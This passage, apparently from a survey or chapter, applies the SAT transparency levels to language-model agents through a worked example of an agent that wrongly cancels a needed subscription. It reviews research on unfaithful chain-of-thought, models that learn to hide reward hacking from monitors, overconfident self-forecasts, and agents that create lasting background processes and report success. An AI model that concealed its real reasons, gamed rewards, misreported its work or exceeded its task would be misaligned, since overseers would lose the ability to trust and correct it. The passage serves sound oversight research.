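The experiments behind the SAT model used systems built for one kind of job, such as planning vehicle routes or carrying a squad's supplies, while a language-model agent takes whatever job its user types in. To see how the levels apply to such an agent, suppose the office manager of a ten-person firm gives one access to the firm's card statements, email and the administrator pages of its software accounts. She types, "Cancel the software subscriptions we're not using."

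The agent finds 23 subscriptions and picks four to cancel: a survey tool at $40 a month, a project board at $80, a video editor at $60 and a photo library at $30. It is right about all but the survey tool, which runs the contact form on the firm's website. Nobody signs in to the tool because it forwards each enquiry by email, so the account looks abandoned. The manager knows about the form and the agent doesn't, much as the participants in Mercado's experiment had read messages that the planner had not taken into account.

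### The subscription agent at each level

Level 1 is the agent's goal, plan and proposed action. Just before the first cancellation, the display might contain:

- Goal as understood: cancel every subscription that nobody has signed in to for 90 days.
- Plan: list the subscriptions, look up the last sign-in for each, pick out the unused ones, cancel them, file the confirmation emails.
- Current step: cancelling (0 of 4 done).
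- Next tool call: submit the cancellation form on the survey tool's billing page.

The manager asked about subscriptions the firm doesn't use, but the agent's version is about sign-ins. She could catch the mistake from that difference, but she could easily miss it because the agent's version sounds like a fair paraphrase of hers. The last line gives her another chance by naming the survey tool. A shorter Level 1 display, such as "Cancelling unused subscriptions", would mention neither sign-ins nor the survey tool.

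Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and constraints. Here it includes the 90-day criterion, which was the agent's own assumption. The agent could see sign-in records for only 21 of the 23 services, so it left the other two alone. It rejected cancelling the tax software, which nobody had opened for seven months, because old emails showed the firm using it every spring. It also rejected moving the survey tool to a free plan, because the manager had asked for cancellations. The missing information is whether any other software depends on the four accounts, which the agent never checked.

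That last item is probably the most useful one on the display. Like the line about fog in Mercado's experiment, it shows the manager what to check. It is also the hardest to produce, because the agent has to notice something it has not looked for.

At Level 3, the agent would forecast the results of the cancellations. They would save $210 a month, or $2,520 a year. The survey tool would delete its 1,400 stored responses after 30 days. The firm could reopen the project board within 60 days with everything in place, but it would lose the old discount on the photo library. The agent would also state how likely each cancellation is to be a mistake.

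To forecast what data would be lost, the agent would have to open the survey account and look at the responses, and it would find that the newest one arrived yesterday. So an agent that has to prepare a Level 3 display may discover its own error. If it doesn't, the manager can still spot the date. Levels 1 and 3 would be enough for a decision here, as Chen and colleagues thought they sometimes would be, but the manager would still need Level 2 to correct the criterion before the agent applied it to the next account.

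### Which features belong to which level

Current agents have features that supply some of this information, though nobody designed most of them with the SAT model in mind.

| Feature | Level | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or to-do list | 1 | The five steps, with the first three ticked off |
| Tool-call log | 1 | Every page opened and form submitted, with the results |
| Reasoning summary | 2 | The 90-day criterion, and why the tax software stays |
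| Preview of changes | 1, sometimes 3 | The four accounts the agent is about to cancel |
| Dry run | 3 | What each vendor's system would close and delete |
| Confidence statement | 3 | Three cancellations rated safe, one doubtful |

Previews are hard to assign to a single level. When a coding agent edits a file, a preview of the new text shows both the proposed action and its complete immediate effect, so it covers Level 1 and the start of Level 3. A filled-in cancellation form shows only the action, without consequences such as the lost responses and the contact form that stops working.

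A dry run, which rehearses an action without carrying it out, would fill that gap where the system supports one. Many programming tools do, but the billing page of a survey tool most likely has only a "cancel" button.

The tool-call log gives Level 1 information about what the agent has already done. A patient expert could learn more from it, for instance by noticing that the agent opened the sign-in records but never the website's settings. But that comprehension would be the expert's own, with little help from the log.

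### What current products display

Developers of coding agents have put the most work into plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor first. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar mode in that company's coding agent, which can switch to planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous. Both modes give the user Level 1 information and a way to correct it, a feature that the Dynamic SAT model added in 2018.

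According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Plans and permission requests are both Level 1 information, but a plan arrives once and is broad enough for people to compare with what they wanted, whereas permission requests can arrive by the hundred and mostly concern harmless commands. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, because a user who wants one small change also has to reject the plan.

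Fewer agents show their reasons. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, based on public documentation and, where possible, hands-on use of their interfaces. Ten agents gave detailed traces of their actions along with visible chain-of-thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Another six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

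Claude Code has a feature that comes close to a good Level 2 display. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, "You should know" notes come from a side agent that occasionally rereads the conversation during longer tasks. It looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the main agent made without mentioning it. For the office manager, that might be a note that the agent had equated "not using" with "no sign-ins", which would help her more than pages of reasoning. But the feature is off by default, and the side agent has no tools, so it could question the criterion but not open the survey account to check whether responses were still arriving.

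Browser and personal agents tend to use narration and approval requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is both a browser agent and a personal one, since it operates a web browser and can connect to a user's email. TechTalks' *How OpenAI’s ChatGPT agent redefines AI capability and risk* (2025) describes how the agent narrates its actions on screen as it works. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* adds that it requests permission before consequential actions, and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. A permission request would show the manager that the agent treats the next click as consequential, but not necessarily what consequences it expects.

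Other browser agents give people less chance to act on what they see. Staufer and colleagues found that users could not easily step in once Perplexity's Comet or the Browser Use agent had started on a request. With an agent like that, the manager might clearly see the survey tool disappear from the display but have no easy way to intervene.

Level 3 gets the least support. Plan lists, logs, narration and approval requests are now ordinary features, but developers' documentation gives far less coverage to showing users what an action will cost, whether they can undo it, or how likely it is to be a mistake. In reporting on autonomy and control, Staufer and colleagues count traces, approval steps and stop buttons, but not forecasts.

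Some of the missing judgement exists inside the products, but software uses it rather than people. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most of its paid individual and team plans, a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic aims this check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the checking model receives the current state of the project, so it can consider what would be lost. What would be lost is a Level 3 question, and the answer mostly determines whether the action goes ahead, in which case the user may never see that answer.

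Such a check could help the office manager. One of Claude Code's default rules blocks the agent from tearing down a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it and the user didn't name it. The manager named no subscriptions, so this rule would probably stop the agent from cancelling the survey tool. It would probably stop the other three cancellations too, because it doesn't depend on whether the firm needs the subscriptions.

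The manager could also ask, "What will we lose if you do this?" An operator of IMPACT could see only the forecasts its designers had chosen to display, whereas a language-model agent can at least try to answer any question. But people tend to ask when they already suspect a problem, and a list of four unused accounts gives her no reason to suspect one.

### A goal inferred from a loose request

In IMPACT, an operator starts by choosing a play, which sets much of the goal shown on the screen. The subscription agent has to infer most of its goal from one sentence. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people often leave out something the agent needs, and tend to be far clearer about the outcome they want than about what the agent is authorised to do. In their example, a personal assistant organising someone's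 busy week may be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and the user may never have said so.

The office manager hasn't defined "not using", and she hasn't said whether the agent should cancel the accounts or bring her a list first. A Level 1 display for this kind of agent should therefore state how the agent understood the request and what it believes it may do without asking. The SAT model has no clear place for the second of these, though Lyons's teamwork model, which covers the division of tasks between robot and human, comes close.

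Repeating the user's words back to them makes the problem worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". Its plan could have read "find old files, then delete them", and a user who had asked for that would have approved it. The display has to show the test the agent will apply, such as "files with 'old' in the name".

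OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users to reduce privacy risks by avoiding vague, open-ended prompts. This advice is good but limited, because to write a precise request, the manager would have had to think of the contact form before she had any reason to.

### A plan that changes after every result

Suppose the project board's vendor will not close an account that still has boards in it. The agent reads the error message, adds a step to its plan and starts deleting the firm's twelve boards. The manager had approved a plan with no deletions. The forecast she read, that the firm could reopen the board within 60 days and find everything in place, is now false.

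Language-model agents normally revise their plans like this as they work, and Syed and colleagues include it in their definition of such an agent. In the theoretical paper *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast these agents with older symbolic planners, which chose from a fixed list of possible actions. A language-model agent develops its path as it works, and an early step can limit its later options in ways that are easy to miss. They argue that perception therefore requires a supervisor to notice a new line in the plan and also recognise whether it is a minor adjustment or a change in the nature of the task.

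The Dynamic SAT model's example of a vehicle stuck in the mud covers some of this. A person can keep up with a vehicle that replans occasionally, but an agent may revise its plan after each of several hundred tool calls, and a display that announced every revision would be useless. It might be better to announce a revision only when it changes the forecast. The manager would then hear that the project board is about to become unrecoverable, but not that the agent retried a web page.

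The effects can also outlast the run. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that turned a passing conversational request into a permanent background process with no stopping condition, then reported success. It attributes this partly to agents' failure to recognise the limits of their own competence. The subscription agent might set up a monthly job that cancels any account nobody has opened lately. The task would look finished at Level 1, but a Level 3 display would have to show what keeps running after the agent has stopped.

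Lou and colleagues add that the agent may change between runs because of a new model, new permissions or stored memories. If the manager learned in spring that the agent always asks before cancelling anything, that knowledge may be out of date by autumn.

### No planner to read the reasons from

Vehicle planners and robots like the ASM can display values that they explicitly compute or store. A route planner calculates an arrival time from distance and speed, and its display can show that number. In a beliefs-desires-intentions design, the agent stores its beliefs and goals as separate entries, so a display can show them directly.

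Most language-model agents have no separate planner or simulator. The same model writes the plan, the tool call and the explanation, all as text. A Level 2 display is therefore more generated text about the plan and the tool call, and it is an open question whether it matches what actually produced the action. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, reflects this distinction between explanation and underlying process in its tiers of transparency. At one tier the agent explains its reasoning in words, and at the next it exposes reasoning that comes from inspecting the components of its neural network.

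The items in a forecast differ in how easily the manager can check them. The $2,520 saving is arithmetic on card statements, which the manager can repeat. The 30-day deletion comes from the survey company's terms, and the agent can link to the page. The chance of error may be based only on the model's stated confidence, with no calculation behind it. All three could look equally authoritative on a screen, so it would help to show where each one came from.

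Mirsky and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which a language model would propose interpretations of what people want, and a separate, structured record would keep each interpretation with its evidence, uncertainty and history. The manager could open the record, find "unused means no sign-in for 90 days (agent's assumption)", and correct it. The agent would then base later decisions on the corrected entry. Mirsky and colleagues note that such records have historically taken a lot of engineering to build. Language models might now supply much of the content, but someone would still have to check it.

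### Actions with little in common

IMPACT's wheel of wedges works because every plan has a speed, a coverage and a set of vehicles. The operator learns the wheel once and then uses it to compare any two plans. The subscription agent reads statements, searches email, exports files, submits forms and may also write to a vendor, and no single set of wedges would fit all of these actions. Actions vary even more across products. The agents that Staufer and colleagues studied include some that update customer records, some that edit files and run commands, and some that click and type on web pages.

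A display can fall back on prose, which can describe anything but takes longer to read than an icon. It could instead show a few properties that almost every action has: whether it can be undone, whether it spends money or destroys data, and whether anyone outside the firm will notice. Anthropic's checking model already sorts actions in roughly this way, so a display could show the user the same categories. Most of these are Level 3 properties, which products now show least.

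### Several agents that talk to one another

Suppose the manager's agent divides the work. One agent gathers sign-in records, a coordinator decides what to cancel, and four others each deal with a vendor.

Some products let a user supervise many agents at once. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a single screen that lists all of a user's background sessions, grouped by whether they need input, are still working or are completed. Each row shows a name, the latest status or question, and a time. Anthropic's announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, presents the screen as a replacement for multiple terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger". The rows provide only a small part of Level 1 information, which is a sensible starting point for someone running ten sessions.

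However, a screen like this directs attention to the agents that ask for it. The agent cancelling the survey tool is not uncertain, so its status would change from "working" to "completed" without a question. If agents often fail to recognise when a task is beyond their competence, as *Agents of Chaos* found, the rows that most need checking may be among those without questions.

A Level 2 explanation can also miss mistakes that arise when agents pass messages to each other. Claude Code can run teams of agents that share a task list and exchange messages, according to Anthropic's documentation. Suppose the first agent reports "no sign-ins for 90 days", the coordinator shortens this to "unused", and the agent that deals with the survey company reads "unused" as approval to cancel. Each agent's reasons are sensible given what it received, so the manager could read the last agent's explanation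 and find nothing wrong, because the mistake arose as the finding passed between agents. In auto mode, Claude Code's checking model reviews each message before delivery, but a safety check is unlikely to flag the word "unused".

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked people who build such systems what transparency should mean for them. They interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, eight in technical jobs and five in roles such as product management and design. All had built a multi-agent tool that they used in their daily work.

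Several of them wanted to see the conversation between agents, but they disagreed about how to show it. One said that if the agents talk as in a group chat, the interface should be a scrollable group chat, and that a business process should appear as a graph with arrows. Another objected that conversation between agents is no reason to give the user a chat window. A third wanted to see at every moment what information each agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen." In the subscription example, that view would show that the last agent had only the word "unused" and that the 90 days had been dropped.

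Participants also disagreed about who needs this information. Some thought it was too early to show the inner workings to ordinary users and that developers needed them first, for debugging. For users, they favoured short summaries and a clear account of what the system can and can't do. One remarked that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely mention its limitations. The SAT model puts an agent's limitations in Level 3, so this is another sign of the same gap. Otherwise, the interviews mostly covered what agents did and why. Forecasts hardly came up, except that one participant's team had tried having models attach a confidence estimate to each reply.

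The catch-22 of the title came from a participant who said that transparency is crucial once a business relies on a system, but that potential customers first want proof that it works. Transparency therefore tends to come late. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about it when something goes wrong, and then want an audit log of what each agent fetched, which tools it picked and what it sent to the other agents. The office manager, for example, would get her log after the website had produced no enquiries for a few weeks.

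We can't tell from thirteen people at one company how common these views are, and they were describing what they would like, not what had helped them catch mistakes. But their requests point to something the SAT model lacks. The model describes a single agent, while a person who supervises a team of agents also needs to see what information passed between them and what was lost on the way.

### Proposals and tests

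Several proposals apply the three levels, or something like them, to modern agents, but they disagree about what each level contains. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) offers a design space with three transparency levels based on Endsley's theory. It places goals at Level 2 and planned actions at Level 3, whereas the SAT model places both at Level 1. Under the 2025 scheme, the plan list in Claude Code would be a Level 3 feature, and Level 3 would seem well supported.

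*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines transparency as visibility into how an agent works, what it is doing and why, with no separate category for predictions. Other designs have layers that are easy to confuse with SAT levels. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes DiLLS, a system that first shows developers an agent's overall plan and status and then lets them open individual operations. These layers differ in how much detail they show, and all of them could contain only Level 1 information.

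Lou and colleagues keep Endsley's levels for describing what the supervisor knows, but they propose a new measure for the third level, projection congruence, which is the degree to which a person and an agent expect the same future and give the same weight to competing goals. The manager and her agent could agree on the saving and the number of lost responses, and still disagree about whether saving $40 a month is worth losing 1,400 responses. An accurate forecast wouldn't reveal this disagreement unless the agent also showed how it had weighed the saving against the lost responses.

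Tests are much scarcer than proposals. In the *AgentGUI* (2026) study, eight people used both a new interface and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded agent runs, such as one in which an agent trained an image classifier. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard. This is encouraging for looking things up in long traces, but the sample was very small and the two interfaces differed in many ways at once. The participants were also finding information, not deciding whether to stop an agent. User tests of Magentic-UI likewise concern its interface, not the SAT levels.

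There seems to be no published controlled test of the SAT levels on a language-model agent, such as one that varies the levels on a single agent and counts how many of its mistakes people catch. The case for using the levels here rests on an analogy with robots and vehicle planners, for which the evidence is mixed.

An experiment like that is feasible, but a language-model agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task, so two participants might supervise quite different runs. The IMPACT team did not face this difficulty. Experimenters could record a few runs with known mistakes and replay them to everyone. Participants could then stop the agent or let it continue, but they could not correct its plan partway and see what it did next.

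## Can an agent's stated reasons and predictions be relied on?

A language-model agent may give reasons that don't match how it reached its recommendation. The laboratory experiments on the SAT model could not reveal this problem, because their displays accurately showed how each recommendation was reached. The experimenters either scripted the reasons or took them from the planner's calculations. Even when the Recommender in the Western Australian experiments miscalculated, its bar charts showed the wrong figures it had used.

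Because a language model's reasoning is generated text, it may leave out whatever led to the action. Suppose the office manager's agent had read an old email in which she complained about the price of the survey tool, and this tipped it towards cancelling. The agent tells her it wants to cancel because nobody has signed in for 90 days. When she replies that sign-ins are a bad test for this account, it finds another reason to cancel. Her correction fails because the agent's decision depended on the email, which it never mentioned.

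Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's stated reasoning reflects what produced its action. An explanation can be faithful but mistaken, as the Recommender's chart was. The explanation that the survey tool had gone 90 days without a sign-in was unfaithful, but a supervisor who checks the sign-in records will find nothing wrong with it because it was accurate.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

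An experimenter usually can't tell what produced a model's answer, but can plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
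3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young collected 10,276 such influenced answers using 498 questions and six types of hint, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

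How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for the office manager, because her agent is much more likely to be swayed by something she says, or by its own earlier decision, than by a stolen answer key.

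Young cites lower rates from an earlier experiment, published in 2025 by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen behind the SAT model), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time. The likely explanations are that Young's hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the two experiments judged acknowledgement differently.

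The scoring method can change measured faithfulness substantially. Young also scored the answers with a method that searched for telltale words before asking any model to judge. This method put overall faithfulness at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and faithfulness for the professor hints at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The reasoning apparently often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was scored, although under both methods models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least a sixth of cases overall.

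Commercial models have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini medical questions with wrong hints, and the models followed the hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its answers to these questions, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some of the models that these tests count as influenced may have switched answers for another reason and had no influence to report. The tests also detect only the causes that experimenters planted, and they mostly use exam questions instead of long tasks with tools. They are good evidence that models leave out real influences, but they don't show how often the office manager's agent does so.

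### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

A developer can accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied its penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

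*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the words would have seen a big improvement while the behaviour got worse.

If that 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and not part of any production model, and nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still disclosed in the reasoning at the end.

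OpenAI had found something similar in a deliberate experiment. According to *CoT Monitoring*, mild penalties on the chain of thought made agents more capable and better behaved, but heavy penalties taught them to hide their intent while they kept cheating at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to avoid strong penalties on the reasoning and accept the drawbacks. Google now cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought.

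Such a policy works only if the company carries it out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. The accident makes it harder for outsiders to rule out that the model learned to hide something, though it does not prove that it did.

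*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising a model's final answer can also make its reasoning less revealing. In one experiment, a model worked out whether an object would set off a detector, and the experimenters penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer. They then checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning, which they had not penalised. A company that trains an agent to sound confident and tidy in its closing messages might therefore also end up with reasoning that expresses fewer of the doubts a supervisor would want to see.

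### What a summary can lose

Many users never see the full reasoning because some products show only a summary, which is itself generated text. A developer complained in a Google forum post, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, that Google had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning in AI Studio with a summary and left the original available only in encrypted form.

The subscription agent's reasoning might include the sentence "I can't tell whether anything else depends on the survey tool, but the account looks dead." A summary could reduce this to "Confirmed that four accounts are inactive." Most of what the summary omits is probably useless, but it also omits the only sentence that would have made the manager think of her contact form.

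Young provides indirect evidence of how much of a model's reasoning can be missing from its answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. The rate fell from 93% to zero for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 99% to 80% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Young takes this gap to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because a short answer has to leave out most of the reasoning anyway, and these were ordinary answers, not summaries written to inform a supervisor. Either way, the reader does not see the acknowledgement.

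Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer may not reveal the real reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted text in models' reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted reasons changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them. A model's account of its answer can therefore be unfaithful even when its reasoning text does drive that answer.

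### Tasks that need written reasoning

Defenders of reasoning text reply that it can be useful without being complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from many of the main AI companies and institutes, calls reasoning text a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. OpenAI researchers found that monitoring an agent's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more accurately than monitoring its actions alone, as Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

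The best argument for this view is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, much as most people need paper for long division, so the text has to contain the steps that led to the answer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a hard science problem while making their reasoning look as if it were about a different science. Neither could fool a monitoring model without becoming significantly less accurate.

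A related test checks whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and looked at whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

This is reassuring when an agent has to plan a complicated attack or a long calculation. It is less reassuring for the survey tool, because a model could quickly judge that "this account looks unused" without writing anything down, then give an explanation that leaves out whatever prompted the judgement. Many of the mistakes an office manager needs to catch are quick judgements like this.

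Newer models may also be better at controlling what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before a benchmark for this ability existed, later turned out to have stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model. The METR result is less reassuring for a model with more control, although having that control doesn't mean the model conceals its reasoning.

For some tasks, a developer can make the mechanism that produces an answer also serve as its explanation. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. An agent could select accounts in a similar way, by running a database query for "last sign-in more than 90 days ago". If the agent didn't edit the list afterwards, the manager would know for certain why the survey tool was on it. She still wouldn't know why the agent chose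 sign-ins as the criterion or 90 days as the cutoff.

### Displays based on a model's activations

Another option is to measure the model's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes its input, instead of relying on its text. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a display for chatbots from these measurements. It tracked six traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity and empathy.

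To find the direction in the network that corresponds to sycophancy, they instructed a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to be sycophantic in some conversations and honest in others. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is a vector, v. During a conversation, the software takes the activations at the end of the user's message, a, and computes how far they point in that direction:

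score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The score is available before the model starts its reply, so it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself.

The experiment divided 246 people into three groups. One saw no scores, another saw a chart computed once from the chatbot's instructions, and the third saw a chart that updated after every message. Everyone chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on the six traits. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the measured scores than people without one (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations), and those with the updating chart came closer than those with the static one (0.32). The charts also reduced people's overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

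These effects are modest, and they are weaker evidence than they look because Karny and colleagues judged people's ratings against the same activation scores that the charts were based on. Someone could do well by remembering the chart, without understanding the chatbot any better. An independent standard, such as other people's ratings of the conversation, would have shown whether their understanding had improved.

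In a reasonable check, the scores closely tracked how strongly the researchers had instructed the model to show each trait. But in simulated conversations, some scores changed much less than others. Messages designed to bring out empathy moved the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy moved its sycophancy score by only 0.06.

Knowing an agent's traits is also far from knowing its reasons. A chart could show the office manager that her agent is currently inclined to agree, but not that it plans to cancel the survey tool because of an old email. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build such a chart, which for most commercial agents means the company that made the model.

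### Can an agent predict its own success?

Level 3 has a similar problem, since an agent's forecast is generated text too. "90% confident" is also ambiguous. The subscription agent might be unsure of a fact, such as whether anyone still uses the survey tool, or of an action's effects, such as whether closing the account deletes the responses. Or it might doubt that the plan is what the manager wanted, even if all four cancellations go perfectly. The manager would look at the account to settle the first doubt, read the vendor's terms for the second and clarify her request for the third, but she can't tell from a single percentage which to do.

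Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a split of this sort. The agent states how confident it is in its next action and, separately, how likely it is that the request lacks an important detail. If the second number is high enough, it asks the user. In a simulated household where half the requests were deliberately incomplete, this improved the agents' F1 score for deciding when to ask by 73% over a single confidence number. F1 rewards both catching incomplete requests and not asking needlessly. Matsnev lists overconfidence as a limitation of all methods that rely on prompting an agent for its confidence, including this one.

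Researchers have studied forecasts about whole tasks much more than forecasts about the side effects of a single action. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It did so before the work, after seeing the finished code, and after seeing the finished code with an instruction to look for bugs.

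| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Chance of rating a success above a failure, after the work | 58% | 51% | 55% |

Every average prediction was much too high. Companies have since released much stronger models, but overconfidence persists. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), models that saw only the description of a task overestimated their success rates by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 41 (the small Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

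Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to fix. If an agent says 73% and succeeds 35% of the time, a product could correct the number using the agent's track record. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction nearly eliminated the average error for GPT-5.2-Codex. The last row of the table shows a worse problem, which is that the estimates barely distinguish successes from failures. A randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only slightly more often than the 50% expected from pure guessing. After correction, almost every run would get a similar, sensible-looking number, and the supervisor still wouldn't know which runs to check. The two problems resemble bias and low sensitivity in people who judge an agent's advice.

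Seeing the finished code didn't clearly improve the models' estimates of success. For all three models, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the agent beforehand identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a browser setting, and estimated a 45% chance of success. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

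Agents also became less confident as they worked, but about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of run.

The instruction to look for bugs was the most useful change. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Displaying that explanation would be far more useful than displaying either percentage, because the user could check that part of the program.

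Training can improve the numbers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state, at each step, its chance of eventually completing the task. The main part of the reward for a stated confidence c was

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time. If it always says 90%, its average reward is 0.43, but if it says 30%, its average reward is 0.79. No other number does better than 30%, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

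In a simulated household, this cut the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to below 12. But the agent had mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. When it attempted the same task several times, it still struggled to tell the good attempts from the bad ones. Such an agent could warn the office manager that cancelling subscriptions often goes wrong, but might not tell her that this time the mistake is the survey tool. Accurate confidence labels in the vehicle experiments had much the same weakness.

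### What a supervisor can check from outside the model

Level 1 is the easiest to verify, because the software that runs the agent's tools can record each action without asking the model. If the agent writes "checked all 23 accounts" and the log contains 21 sign-in records, the manager should trust the log. A display should therefore take its list of completed steps from the log, not the agent's narration. Syed and colleagues include poor audit trails among the ways agents fail, so not every product will have a good enough log. An entry such as "ran script" may also reveal little about what the script did.

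The agent's stated goal is also Level 1, but it is generated text, like its stated reasons, so the manager has to check it against the actions in the log.

At Level 2, people can check the facts an agent cites, but they can't tell by reading its explanation whether those facts affected its decision. Syed and colleagues give the example of a medical report with invented citations, which a reader could discover by looking them up. Finding out whether sign-ins drove the choice of the survey tool would require an experiment like the hint test. Someone could rerun the agent on a copy of the records changed to show a sign-in yesterday, and see whether the tool is still on the list. They would need several runs because the agent may behave differently each time. That is too much work for a manager reviewing a $40 subscription, but a developer could do it for common tasks before release.

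Some Level 3 forecasts can be checked in advance against a vendor's terms or with a dry run. Others can be checked only against the outcome, and checking a probability takes a long record of similar cases, since one bad cancellation doesn't refute "90% safe". Waiting is acceptable only while the action can still be reversed. The manager has 30 days before the survey company deletes her responses, so a test enquiry through the website's contact form on the day of the cancellation would show the mistake in time.

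## What happens when people supervise language-model agents through these displays?

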